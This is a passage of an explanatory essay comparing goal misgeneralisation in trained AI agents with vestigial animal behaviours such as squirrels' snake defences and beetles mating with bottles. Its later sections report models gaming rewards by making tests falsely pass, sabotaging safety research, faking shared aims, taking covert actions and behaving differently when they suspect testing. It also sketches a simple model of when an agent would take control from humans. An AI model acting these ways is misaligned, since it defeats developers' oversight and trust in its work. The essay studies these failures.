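This failure is harder to find in language models, partly because nobody can list everything that accompanied a good score in their training. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for something like it in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. It collected the key every time a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, it still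 picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games. If so, the key would be a cue from training that no longer means anything. But the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with a key and no door, so the key distracted it without replacing the goal. Picking up a key on an equally short path doesn't lengthen the route. The instructions also explained what keys and doors do, which gave the model some reason to treat keys as useful. The two-path result is therefore evidence of a bias, but only weak evidence of a misplaced goal.

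Such a bias may have more effect in longer tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward agents for appearing correct, and that a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One proposed remedy is to score each step of the work instead of the final result. The review notes that the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that scoring steps would reveal an agent pursuing the wrong objective. In CoinRun, for example, a judge who scored each jump would have found nothing wrong with an agent that was running past the coin.

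*Just Do It!?* (2025) tests language-model agents that operate computers for a related failure, "blind goal-directedness", in which an agent keeps pursuing an objective when it should have stopped to question it. Such an agent sticks too closely to its assigned goal, whereas the CoinRun agent had learned a different one. The study's automated judge was instructed to flag too many cases rather than miss any, so its counts are probably too high.

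*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, starts to misbehave much more widely. In emergent misalignment the training examples themselves are at fault, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the model learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In both failures, the training doesn't settle what the model will do in situations it didn't cover.

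### Inside the maze agent

The researchers had to alter the wall before the CoinRun agent's behaviour could show whether it was heading there. Another approach is to look inside the network for what it is tracking. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents this way. It had trained in mazes with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right.

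They first studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent came to a fork between the cheese and the corner. It went to the cheese in about 71% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Three distances predicted its choice in 82% of mazes. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. An agent that chose by path length would not need the straight-line distance, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the approach, much as a sign stimulus would.

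The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In eleven of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. Values from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. Raising a single number out of 32,768 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

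Editing the channels gave only partial control. It worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, and even editing all eleven channels worked less well than moving the real cheese, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Still, the edits are good evidence that the network represents where the cheese is and uses that information to choose its moves.

The evidence from inside language models is weaker. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate. Many of its errors may therefore come from misjudging where things are rather than from pursuing another goal. But when the researchers altered the internal activity, the model's choices changed only if they altered all the layers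 at once. The probes show that the information is present, but how the model uses it remains unclear.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to separating cue from goal in a language model. The method uses probes to track whether the model judges that a solution does the task and, separately, whether it expects an automatic check to accept the solution. The test set includes solutions that score at least 0.8 on the check but less than 0.1 on the real task. Like moving the coin, these solutions separate a cue and a goal that usually go together.

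### A goal or a bundle of responses

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can objectively measure whether a system pursues a goal (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025). If they are right, an agent that we describe as pursuing the corner may only have learned a collection of responses, such as "at a fork, go up or right".

They argue that one behavior can fit many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and each description can be split further. The permeable wall in CoinRun ruled out one description of what the agent does and left many others possible. They also point out that different networks can do the same thing in different ways, so networks with the same goal may share no internal feature that identifies it. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one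 of two tasks, and a probe of the networks' weights could not identify which task a network had learned.

That experiment is weak evidence against Mini and colleagues, who examined a single network's activity and then altered it. The argument about detail is stronger, but it also applies to people and animals. Adams and Dickinson could not have said exactly what their rats wanted, but they showed that the rats' pressing depended on the value of one kind of pellet. A description that predicts what an agent will do when something changes can be useful even if other descriptions are possible.

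Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to choose between the two kinds of description. They calculate how probable a path would be if it came from an agent heading for some fixed square, and how probable if it came from a "device" that only reacts to what is in front of it. For paths that led reliably to the wrong square, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had made them. For paths that imitated a loss of skill, the probability was 0.07. However, the researchers generated these paths with simple rules, not a trained network, and the device could respond only to the type of square directly ahead. The method can therefore reject a device with very crude responses, but one with more varied responses might explain the same paths.

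A more demanding test is to look for a plan and then change it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They used probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. They saw these predictions join into routes from boxes to targets, and saw the agent replace a blocked route with a longer one. They could also steer the agent by altering its internal plan. If a goal is defined as a represented outcome that an agent can reach by new means, there is good reason to say this agent has one.

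The same steps could help settle the question for the maze agent. Researchers could copy in values from another maze, so that the network registers cheese at a spot away from the route to the corner, and then wall off the shortest path to that spot. An agent whose goal is the cheese should take the next shortest path about as reliably as it does when real cheese is there. An agent with only a bundle of responses would be more likely to fail at the new wall or drift back towards the corner.

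Such a test needs some care because the effects of editing a network depend heavily on where and how strongly one edits it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes. An edit can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself and activate normally dormant pathways, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). The agent may then behave as the researchers predicted, but for a different reason than they proposed. Copying values from real mazes is less risky than inventing them, though the combination of old and new values may still be unnatural.

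The corner would be the more important case, because the agent was not supposed to learn it as a goal. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese but identified no comparable channels for the corner. If the agent represents the corner as a target, researchers should be able to find that representation and change the target's location, and the agent should then go somewhere else. If the agent has only a general tendency to move up and to the right, it has learned a drive, and it should be unable to find a new way to the corner when the only open path first leads down and to the left.

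## How natural selection and training install, keep and remove a behaviour

Gradient descent put the maze agent's disposition directly into the network that chooses its moves, whether that disposition is a goal of reaching the corner or only a tendency to move up and to the right. Natural selection works less directly. It changes how common different genes are, the genes guide the growth of a brain, and in many species the brain then learns much of what the animal does.

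Natural selection and training also differ in how they remove a behaviour. A population of squirrels can lose a useless behaviour over thousands of generations without anyone noticing that it is useless. A trained network keeps its behaviour until developers change the weights, though they can do that in weeks.

### Genes that build a learner

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory of the brain by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and has to learn nearly everything, and a mostly inborn steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem produces the signals that the learning subsystem learns from, much like rewards in reinforcement learning. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything, so animals evolved to find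 more immediate things rewarding, such as food, warmth and play. The essay suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks. Many details of the theory are untested, but if it is roughly right, each inborn reward is a proxy for survival and reproduction that the animal learns to pursue.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that this arrangement makes evolution a poor guide to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly increase and its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

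Pope attributes that growth to the gap between how fast brains learn and how slowly selection works. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. In most animals, all this learning is lost when the animal dies. Humans began passing some of it on through culture, and their abilities then grew much faster than selection alone could have managed. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of short-lived learners, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

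Pope also disputes the usual story that evolution trained people on the savannah to seek sugar and they now misbehave because ice cream is plentiful. Each person starts afresh and learns from the rewards of their own life, so someone who loves ice cream has eaten it and enjoyed it. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two separate training runs in different surroundings, whereas goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun involved one trained agent that faced both the old levels and the new.

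This seems right about ice cream, but the argument is much weaker for inborn responses. A gull chick fresh from an incubator pecks at a striped rod before any parent has fed it, so rewards in its own life can't explain the preference. Selection among its ancestors produced the preference, as training produces behaviour in an AI agent, and the chick's first day resembles the use of the trained agent. The lever-pressing rats are the kind of evidence Pope should prefer, because they learned the action and then failed to adjust it within one lifetime.

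Pope judges comparisons with evolution by whether the mechanism behind evolution's failures also operates in AI development. The two-level arrangement mostly does not. But the gull's preference for giant eggs and the agent's hoarding of keys have a simpler cause in common, which is that nothing penalised the excess while selection or training shaped the behaviour. Evolution may therefore be a fair example of this mechanism even if it is poor evidence about sudden jumps in ability.

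### Developers in evolution's place

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, also rejects the comparison between evolution and a training run. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason about almost any subject, as people can.) Byrnes instead compares evolution to the developers, the genome to the code they write, lifetime learning to training, and the adult to the trained model.

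Byrnes's main reason is that automated search suits some kinds of design better than others. It works well for programs that are very complicated but take little computing power to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so he expects people to keep writing them and leave the rest to training.

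Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, turns the comparison into a story. A designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago to have many descendants. She gives them a learning algorithm and some sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests them in the Africa of the time, adjusts the design and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, using birth control, and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games. The drives still work as she built them, but the humans have changed their surroundings so much that the results surprise her.

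Pope and Byrnes share most premises but draw different conclusions. Pope thinks developers can avoid evolution's result because they choose the data and rewards directly. Byrnes thinks they could choose sensible rewards and still be surprised if a system keeps learning and creates situations nobody tested. He accepts that Ev stayed away for 100,000 years and that developers can test, inspect and supervise their systems, but he doubts whether they could keep up with a system that constantly invents new options.

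For now, Ev's story fits possible future systems better than language models. As the essay in Asterisk points out, no current AI learns fully continuously, and a model's store of knowledge is fixed once training ends. But Byrnes's comparison does draw attention to the selection that already happens when developers try several versions of a training method and keep the one that scores best. OpenAI similarly released the GPT-4o update because trial users liked it. If the scores are imperfect, developers can select for a proxy in this way too, even before gradient descent acts on it.

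### What a language model starts with

Pretraining has no obvious place in either comparison. Before developers start rewarding a language model, it has learned to predict a huge amount of human text, and it can represent honesty, flattery, cheating and what a user probably meant. Squirrels have no concept of how many descendants they have, and the humans in Ev's test population had no concept of genetic fitness. Selection can't favour animals that want a result if none of them can represent it, so it has to work through proxies such as sweetness. Developers can name the result they want and train a model that already has some concept of it.

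Byrnes summarises a related argument by Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge that people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. For example, someone can oppose plagues without knowing how to make one. A model that has learned human preferences might therefore apply them to actions far beyond what it, or anyone, can currently do.

But a model can have a concept and not act on it, as when models in ManagerBench recognised that an option was harmful and chose it anyway. Training may also strengthen a different concept from the one developers had in mind. If a task happens to reward cheating, training may strengthen the model's existing concept of a cheat, along with other traits that human writers associate with cheats. A squirrel that learns to steal from a bird feeder has no such associations to draw on. Human text therefore makes it easier for training to produce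 the intended behaviour, but also some unintended ones.

### Squirrels that still recognise snakes

Biologists can study how long a behaviour lasts by finding populations that no longer need it. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) use "relaxed selection" for cases in which a source of selection that used to maintain a trait weakens or disappears. They think this change alone doesn't support a clear prediction, because other selection on the trait continues.

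The best-known case is the California ground squirrel, which harasses rattlesnakes, sometimes by throwing sand, and has blood that can resist their venom. Squirrels in the Lake Tahoe basin have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They still recognise snakes but have lost nearly all their resistance to venom. Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about 3 million years and have neither the behavioural defence nor the resistance.

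*Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System* (Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings, 1990) compared lab-born Arctic squirrels with California squirrels that had no experience of snakes. Each squirrel met a gopher snake for ten minutes, both above ground and in an artificial burrow. In separate trials it met a rat, which moved freely in the burrow but was inside an opaque nylon bag above ground. Above ground, the California squirrels waved their tails only at the snake, and in the burrow they harassed it more than twice as much as the rat. The Arctic squirrels used many of the same movements but did not distinguish between snake and rat. Above ground they also went closer than the California squirrels did, and the snake struck at them more. The movements had survived, perhaps because they have other uses, but snakes no longer specifically triggered them.

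Smith, Coss and colleagues (1993), in *Development of Antisnake Defenses in California Ground Squirrels (Spermophilus Beecheyi)*, studied an earlier stage of the process. In one population that had lived with few or no rattlesnakes for an estimated 9,000 years, resistance to venom was about 59% lower than in squirrels from a place with many rattlesnakes. If resistance fell by the same proportion every year, it would halve about every 7,000 years, and only about 0.1% would remain after 70,000. This estimate agrees well with the squirrels at Lake Tahoe, although they are a different population.

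The squirrels' behaviour had changed too. Lab-born pups from the site with few rattlesnakes were more aggressive towards a gopher snake, which has no venom, than towards a rattlesnake. Pups from the site with both snakes treated them as similarly dangerous. Smith and colleagues suggest that where rattlesnakes are rare, a squirrel can attack a gopher snake with little risk of mistaking a rattlesnake for one.

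Gopher snakes still threatened these squirrels, so a general wariness of snakes remained useful. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* describes a similar pattern in kangaroos and wallabies. Species that lost all their predators apparently soon lost their defensive behaviour, while those that lost only one or two changed little, even in their response to the missing predators. Lake Tahoe has no predatory snakes left, so it is the more convincing case of a behaviour that outlived its danger.

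### Other behaviours without a use

In a review of many such cases, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, note that behaviour often seems to last longer than the bodily traits that went with it. These are some of their examples:

| Behaviour | What changed | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Guppies swim in schools | Researchers moved them to a place with few predators | No change after 16 years, or about 50 generations |
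| Impala, wildebeest and warthogs respond to lion calls | No lions | No change after up to 20 generations |
| Village weavers throw out foreign eggs | No cuckoos | At least 100–200 years |
| Baltic clams burrow away from crabs | No crabs | Several thousand years |
| Atlantic mollies choose mates by sight | They live in dark caves | Up to 10,000 years |
| Other birds throw out foreign eggs | No birds that lay eggs in their nests | Up to 3 million years |

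How long a useless behaviour lasts evidently varies. Some birds kept their defence against foreign eggs for about as long as the Arctic squirrels took to lose theirs against snakes, or longer. Another guppy population did reduce its defences, over about 100 generations. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, lost their wariness of predators within 13 generations on an island without any. Rayner and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate persistence, and they note that nobody has tested statistically whether behaviour outlasts bodily traits.

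A behaviour might outlast the organ it depends on for several reasons. A defence that an animal uses only when it sees a predator takes almost no energy where there are no predators, whereas an organ takes energy to grow and maintain even when the animal doesn't use it. Losing the organ can also help the behaviour persist. On some Hawaiian islands, a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song, and several kinds of silent male have evolved. Their wings no longer make a sound, but the males still rub them together. In one kind, this effort had not declined after about 50 generations, although it uses energy. Once the wings were silent, the movement no longer attracted flies, so selection against it became much weaker.

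The movement may also persist because the nerve circuits that produce it take part in other behaviour, so a mutation that disabled them could do more harm than good. Lahti and colleagues call this effect "buttressing pleiotropy", but as of 2009 nobody had demonstrated it directly in a natural population.

Rattlesnakes on several islands in the Gulf of California largely lack working rattles but still shake their tails. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* treats this as a problem for the theory that the snakes lost their rattles through relaxed selection, because the behaviour should have declined too. A possible explanation, based on the crickets, is that once the rattle is gone, the silent and fairly rare shaking reduces the snake's fitness too little for selection to remove it.

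### How long removal takes

A short calculation shows why the timescales differ so much. Suppose that one inherited variant causes a behaviour and reduces its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s*. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers is then multiplied by 1 − *s* in every generation. For carriers to fall from 99% of the population to 1%, that ratio must fall from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is

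*t* = ln(9,801) / −ln(1 − *s*) ≈ 9.2/*s*

when *s* is small. A behaviour that costs 1% of reproductive success takes about 920 generations to disappear. One that costs 0.01% takes about 92,000.

Disadvantages that small are easy to imagine. Rayner and colleagues mention that ground squirrels in places without dangerous snakes are still wary of sticks that look like snakes. If a squirrel has a one in ten chance of being frightened by such a stick during its life, and the fright reduces its expected offspring by 0.1%, then *s* is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. With one generation a year, the fear would outlast the 70,000 years at Lake Tahoe. Any variant that reduced expected offspring by more than about 0.013% per generation should have nearly vanished there by now.

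The formula assumes that 1% of the population already lacks the behaviour. If every animal has it, selection can't remove it until a suitable mutation arises. Chance matters more than selection when *s* is well below about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of breeding animals. With 5,000 animals, that threshold is 0.0001. A trait's disadvantages can also change over time. Lahti and colleagues describe potato beetles in New England for which one disadvantage of insecticide resistance declined between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genes had compensated for it. Most behaviour depends on many genes, so the formula is more useful for explaining the range of timescales than for predicting any one of them.

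### Beetles on beer bottles

A quick change in an animal's surroundings can make an old response harmful. A cue that used to lead the animal to good results now leads it to a worse choice than others it could make. Ecologists call this an evolutionary trap.

*Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), by Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, describes males of a large brown jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. The researchers put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles in total, and none left until the researchers pulled it off. One male persisted while ants were biting him. The bottles were shiny and brown, with rows of small bumps that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. The beetles ignored a wine bottle of a different shade.

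The observations of six beetles show that the mistake happens, but they are too few to show that it harms the population. They also don't show that males prefer a bottle to a female, which would make the bottle a supernormal stimulus in the strict sense. But the response is clearly useless and probably harmful to the males.

According to the formula, selection should remove a harmful mistake quickly. If males that try to mate with bottles have 10% fewer offspring as a result, they would drop from 99% to 1% of the population in about 90 generations. This requires that some males can already tell a bottle from a female. If none can, the beetles will keep trying to mate with bottles for as long as people drop them, and a harmful enough trap could wipe out a population before a better variant appears. People could solve the problem much sooner by picking up the bottles.

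### Weights that do not change

The formula doesn't apply to a model whose weights are fixed in use, because there are no generations and no variants to select between. A disposition that was useless at release will be just as strong after a million conversations, even if instructions or stored memories sometimes mask it. Every copy also has the same weights, so a trap that catches one copy can catch them all, whereas a beetle population may include individuals that resist a given trap.

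Unused dispositions can fade during further training, but this may also be slow. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It resembles what Lahti and colleagues call a constitutive cost, the disadvantage of having a trait whether or not it is useful. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that nothing else affects shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step and needs about 69,000 steps to halve. A short training run of 1,000 steps would shrink it by 1%. Most weights contribute to many behaviours, so training on other tasks may overwrite an unwanted disposition by accident, or may maintain it, as shared nerve circuits may maintain the crickets' wing movements.

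### Correcting a model

Unlike natural selection, developers can look ahead. They can notice a failure, form an idea of its cause, and change the data or the reward before the failure does much harm. Selection acts only after some animals have done worse than others, and only on variants that already exist.

A behaviour can be easy to remove after training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to misbehave in many other areas. Further training on a few hundred good examples corrected the models' behaviour. This is the most favourable case, though, because a short period of training had only just installed the misbehaviour.

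In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a harder test, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Both rates fell about thirtyfold, but at 0.4%, a million similar tasks would still produce 4,000 covert actions. The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

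Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) shows how a correction can look complete when it isn't. Reward hacking means getting a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program falsely report that it passed its tests. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks and trained it on real coding tasks they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

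They then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Someone who had run only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved. A biologist could make the same mistake about the squirrels at Lake Tahoe, which don't show their response to snakes until someone presents them with one.

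Three measures did work: preventing the cheating in the first place, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable. With the third measure, the model cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The actions and rewards were much the same as before, so the wider misbehaviour must have depended partly on what the cheating meant in context. This supports the idea that the human concepts a language model has learned affect how a behaviour spreads. There is no equivalent for a fox, because nobody can tell it that killing gulls is acceptable.

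The researchers taught the model about cheating and picked tasks where cheating would succeed, so their figures don't measure how often it happens in normal training. The study is better evidence about how such behaviour spreads and how to remove it once it has appeared.

### What comes back and what gets passed on

A behaviour that developers have suppressed may return if someone trains the model again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined this for dangerous knowledge rather than a drive. The researchers removed texts related to biological threats from the data before pretraining. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such texts, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. If the same is true of drives, preventing one from forming should be more reliable than suppressing it later.

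Animal defences can return as well. According to Rayner and colleagues, sticklebacks in freshwater lakes have lost much of their armour but kept many of their responses to predators. In a lake where people introduced trout, those responses quickly became stronger. In another lake, the loss of armour contributed to the sticklebacks' extinction after pike arrived. The first population's leftover responses became useful again, whereas the return of a behaviour that developers have suppressed is usually a problem.

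Replacing a model doesn't necessarily get rid of its dispositions either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on the filtered lists, and it named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or a closely matched point. Developers who train a new model on an old one's output might therefore pass on a disposition that nobody can see in the data. Most animals have no such way to pass on what they learn during their lives to the next generation.

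Correction also takes time. In the Stanford study of language models, the weaknesses that disappeared took 16 months on average to do so. That is extremely fast compared with the squirrels, but long enough for a flawed model to have been in use for most of its life. These studies measure different behaviours in different ways, so they don't give a general rate at which removed behaviours return.

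The table sets out how each difference affects the case for expecting AI systems to keep pursuing proxies as animals do.

| Difference | Which way it cuts | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shapes genes that build a learner, while gradient training shapes the acting network | Weakens the comparison for learned human tastes, much less for inborn responses | The difference is certain, but its importance is disputed |
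| Language models start with concepts from human text | Both ways: developers can train towards a concept the model already has, but bad behaviour can spread through related concepts | Good evidence for the concepts, and experimental evidence for the spread |
| Animal populations can slowly lose a useless behaviour, while fixed weights stay the same | Makes a proxy more persistent in a model until someone retrains it | Certain for fixed weights; animal timescales vary enormously and many are rough estimates |
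| All copies of a model share the same weights, while animals vary | Makes a single failure more widespread in AI | Certain for exact copies |
| Developers can foresee or notice a failure and retrain | Makes proxies easier to correct in AI | Large reductions are well documented, but complete removal is hard to demonstrate |
| Models can pass on dispositions through training data | Makes proxies harder to get rid of in AI | Shown in experiments with closely related models; its importance in practice is unclear |

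## Whether animal drives are evidence about the goals of capable AI

A proxy that developers can't easily remove is a nuisance in a maze, but it could be a catastrophe in a system far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want companies to stop trying to build such a system, think that squirrels and beavers help to show what it would want. They expect it to pursue something that looks pointless to people, and to cause human extinction as a side effect. Their argument in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* has roughly five steps:

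1. Natural selection gave animals shallow drives, because those drives worked long before any animal could understand why.
2. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever improves behaviour soonest, whether or not the developers had it in mind.
3. AI systems will therefore acquire drives that only roughly match what their developers intended.
4. A system that becomes much more capable will probably keep some of those drives and pursue them as goals.
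5. Greater ability creates new options, which will pull what the system pursues further away from what the developers intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat shallow drives as only one example of how training could go wrong. They think any method of growing a mind, rather than designing it part by part, will run into complications of some kind. Showing that AI systems don't acquire squirrel-like drives would therefore answer only part of their case.

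### Squirrels, beavers and sweets

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a squirrel that wants only to spread its genes. It stores nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring, and might hide them where it could easily find them but thieves wouldn't look. Such a squirrel is possible in principle, but it would have to understand winter, food and mating, and how they are connected. Real squirrels had to survive winters without a brain capable of that, so selection favoured the ones that buried nuts without a plan.

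Squirrel hoarding is a good example of how a useful behaviour can exist without a goal behind it. But no squirrel has become intelligent enough to reconsider its hoarding, so the example can't show what happens to a drive when the animal or AI that has it becomes much more capable. The beavers that reportedly built over a loudspeaker are an example of a drive that involves some skill. Yudkowsky and Soares write that beavers completely ignore visible leaks that make no noise, which overstates the evidence.

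The human drive to eat sweet food is the most relevant case. To make people want nutrition itself, selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, for knowing which foods are healthy, and for connecting this knowledge to appetite. It was much easier to connect pleasure to a few tastes. People later became clever enough to make sweets, so unlike gull chicks, they created the exaggerated cue themselves. Here, greater ability widened the gap between sweetness and the nutrition it used to indicate.

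Ability can also narrow the gap. John and colleagues give the example of aspartame, an artificial sweetener that activates the sweet receptor about 200 times as strongly as ordinary sugar. People choose diet cola because it satisfies an old drive for sweetness with very few calories. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat. Ability helps people get whatever they want, and most people want to be healthy as well as to eat sweets. By the same reasoning, a more capable AI system would depart from its developers' intention only to the extent that it didn't share that intention.

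None of these animal cases is evidence about gradient descent. The best evidence about it comes from trained agents such as the one in CoinRun, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also uses as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on flattery, which they compare to the squirrel's urge to hoard. Flattery is a less fitting example because some raters do prefer flattering answers, so a model that flatters them may have learned exactly what its training rewarded. Their stronger argument about flattery, which doesn't depend on animals, is that the training data don't clearly separate being helpful from getting people to call you helpful, so a model could learn either.

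The claim that a much more capable system would keep its early drives has the least evidence. Gradient descent may favor whatever works soonest, but it keeps changing the weights and can overwrite what was learned first. Brown and Young's maze agents kept a preference for the features of their first goal after training on a second, but they were small networks in simple mazes and had no way to detect that their preferences were out of date.

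### A drive that can plan

A goose that draws her bill back over empty ground does no harm. She isn't looking for another way to get what the movement is for, and at the nest she stops. The worry about AI requires a system that represents its proxy as an outcome and finds new ways to reach it, including ways around its developers' attempts to stop it. Animals differ greatly in how close they come to this:

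| Animal | What it seems to pursue | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Greylag goose | Possibly the pressure of an egg on her bill | None from egg-rolling |
| Beaver | Less noise from running water, if the popular accounts are right | Fits its building to the place, which may not require a plan |
| Laboratory rat | Food it likes | Presses less for a food it has learned to dislike |
| Western scrub-jay | Food for the next morning | Stores food where it has learned it will be hungry |
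| Human | Sweets, sex, children and much else | Invents new means |

Apart from humans, the rat is the closest animal comparison to a capable AI pursuing an outdated goal. It predicts which food the lever will bring and acts on that prediction, and its liking for that food is a proxy for nutrition that can be out of date. The jay seems to plan further ahead, but it plans for food it will actually need, so its drive still serves its purpose. Neither animal can do much to change its situation; a rat, for example, can't build a better lever or stop the experimenter from taking the lever away.

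Even a good planner with a slightly wrong goal may be harmless. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned because people don't want it to have that goal, but this is hardly a reason to expect it to take power from anyone. An argument that misalignment would lead to catastrophe needs a much stronger kind of misalignment. One candidate is "rapid swamping", in which the system cares more about reaching some achievable amount of its goal than about the harm of disempowering humanity.

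A simple model shows what swamping depends on. Suppose that an agent likes collecting keys, and that *v* is the value it places on a given number of them. It can get *A* keys while people remain in control and *B* keys if it takes control itself, and it counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of *D*. Leaving aside the risk of failure, it will take control if

*v*(*B*) − *v*(*A*) > *D*

Suppose an agent would get 1,000 keys (*A*) without taking control and a million (*B*) by taking it, and that taking control has a drawback (*D*) equivalent to losing 10,000 in value. An agent that values every key at 1 would gain 999,000 from the extra keys, which is more than *D*, so it takes control. An agent that values only the first 2,000 keys would gain 1,000, which is less than *D*, so it doesn't. If *D* were zero, both agents would take control.

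The animal evidence has some bearing on *v*. The foxes at Ravenglass and the gulls that preferred oversized eggs suggest that a drive can lack a limit if the animal never needed one. Thirst, by contrast, normally ends when an animal has drunk enough. But the animal evidence has almost no bearing on *D*, which depends on how well developers can train a system to care about people.

### Contraception, fertility treatment and sperm donation

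Humans matter to the argument because they combine drives that evolved as proxies with long-range planning and the ability to reshape their surroundings. They can also understand what selection favoured. In 1964, William Hamilton gave biologists a precise concept of it, inclusive fitness, which measures how far an individual's behaviour spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. Anyone can now read about inclusive fitness, but almost nobody adopts it as a goal. People use contraception, for example, which lets them enjoy sex without having children.

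However, contraception alone is a poor test. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that many people stop using it because they want children, and some go through in vitro fertilisation to have them. Our ancestors had no such treatment, so having children is a goal for these people, not just a by-product of a drive for sex.

A commenter on that essay proposes sperm donation as a sharper test. Some men have fathered hundreds of children this way while giving up little, but nearly all men pass up the chance. A man who would otherwise have two children and fathers 200 more has multiplied his offspring by 101. For comparison, the commenter puts the advantage of digesting milk as an adult, among the largest known in human evolution, at about 5%. Many clinics limit how many families one donor can help, but even ten families with one child each would take him from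 two children to twelve.

Fertility treatment and sperm donation are both new, but people will go to great trouble for a child they can raise and almost none for descendants they will never meet. A man might feel uneasy about having children he can't look after, but that wouldn't stop him if he cared only about spreading his genes. The desire to raise children is still a proxy for fitness, though a closer one than the desire for sex.

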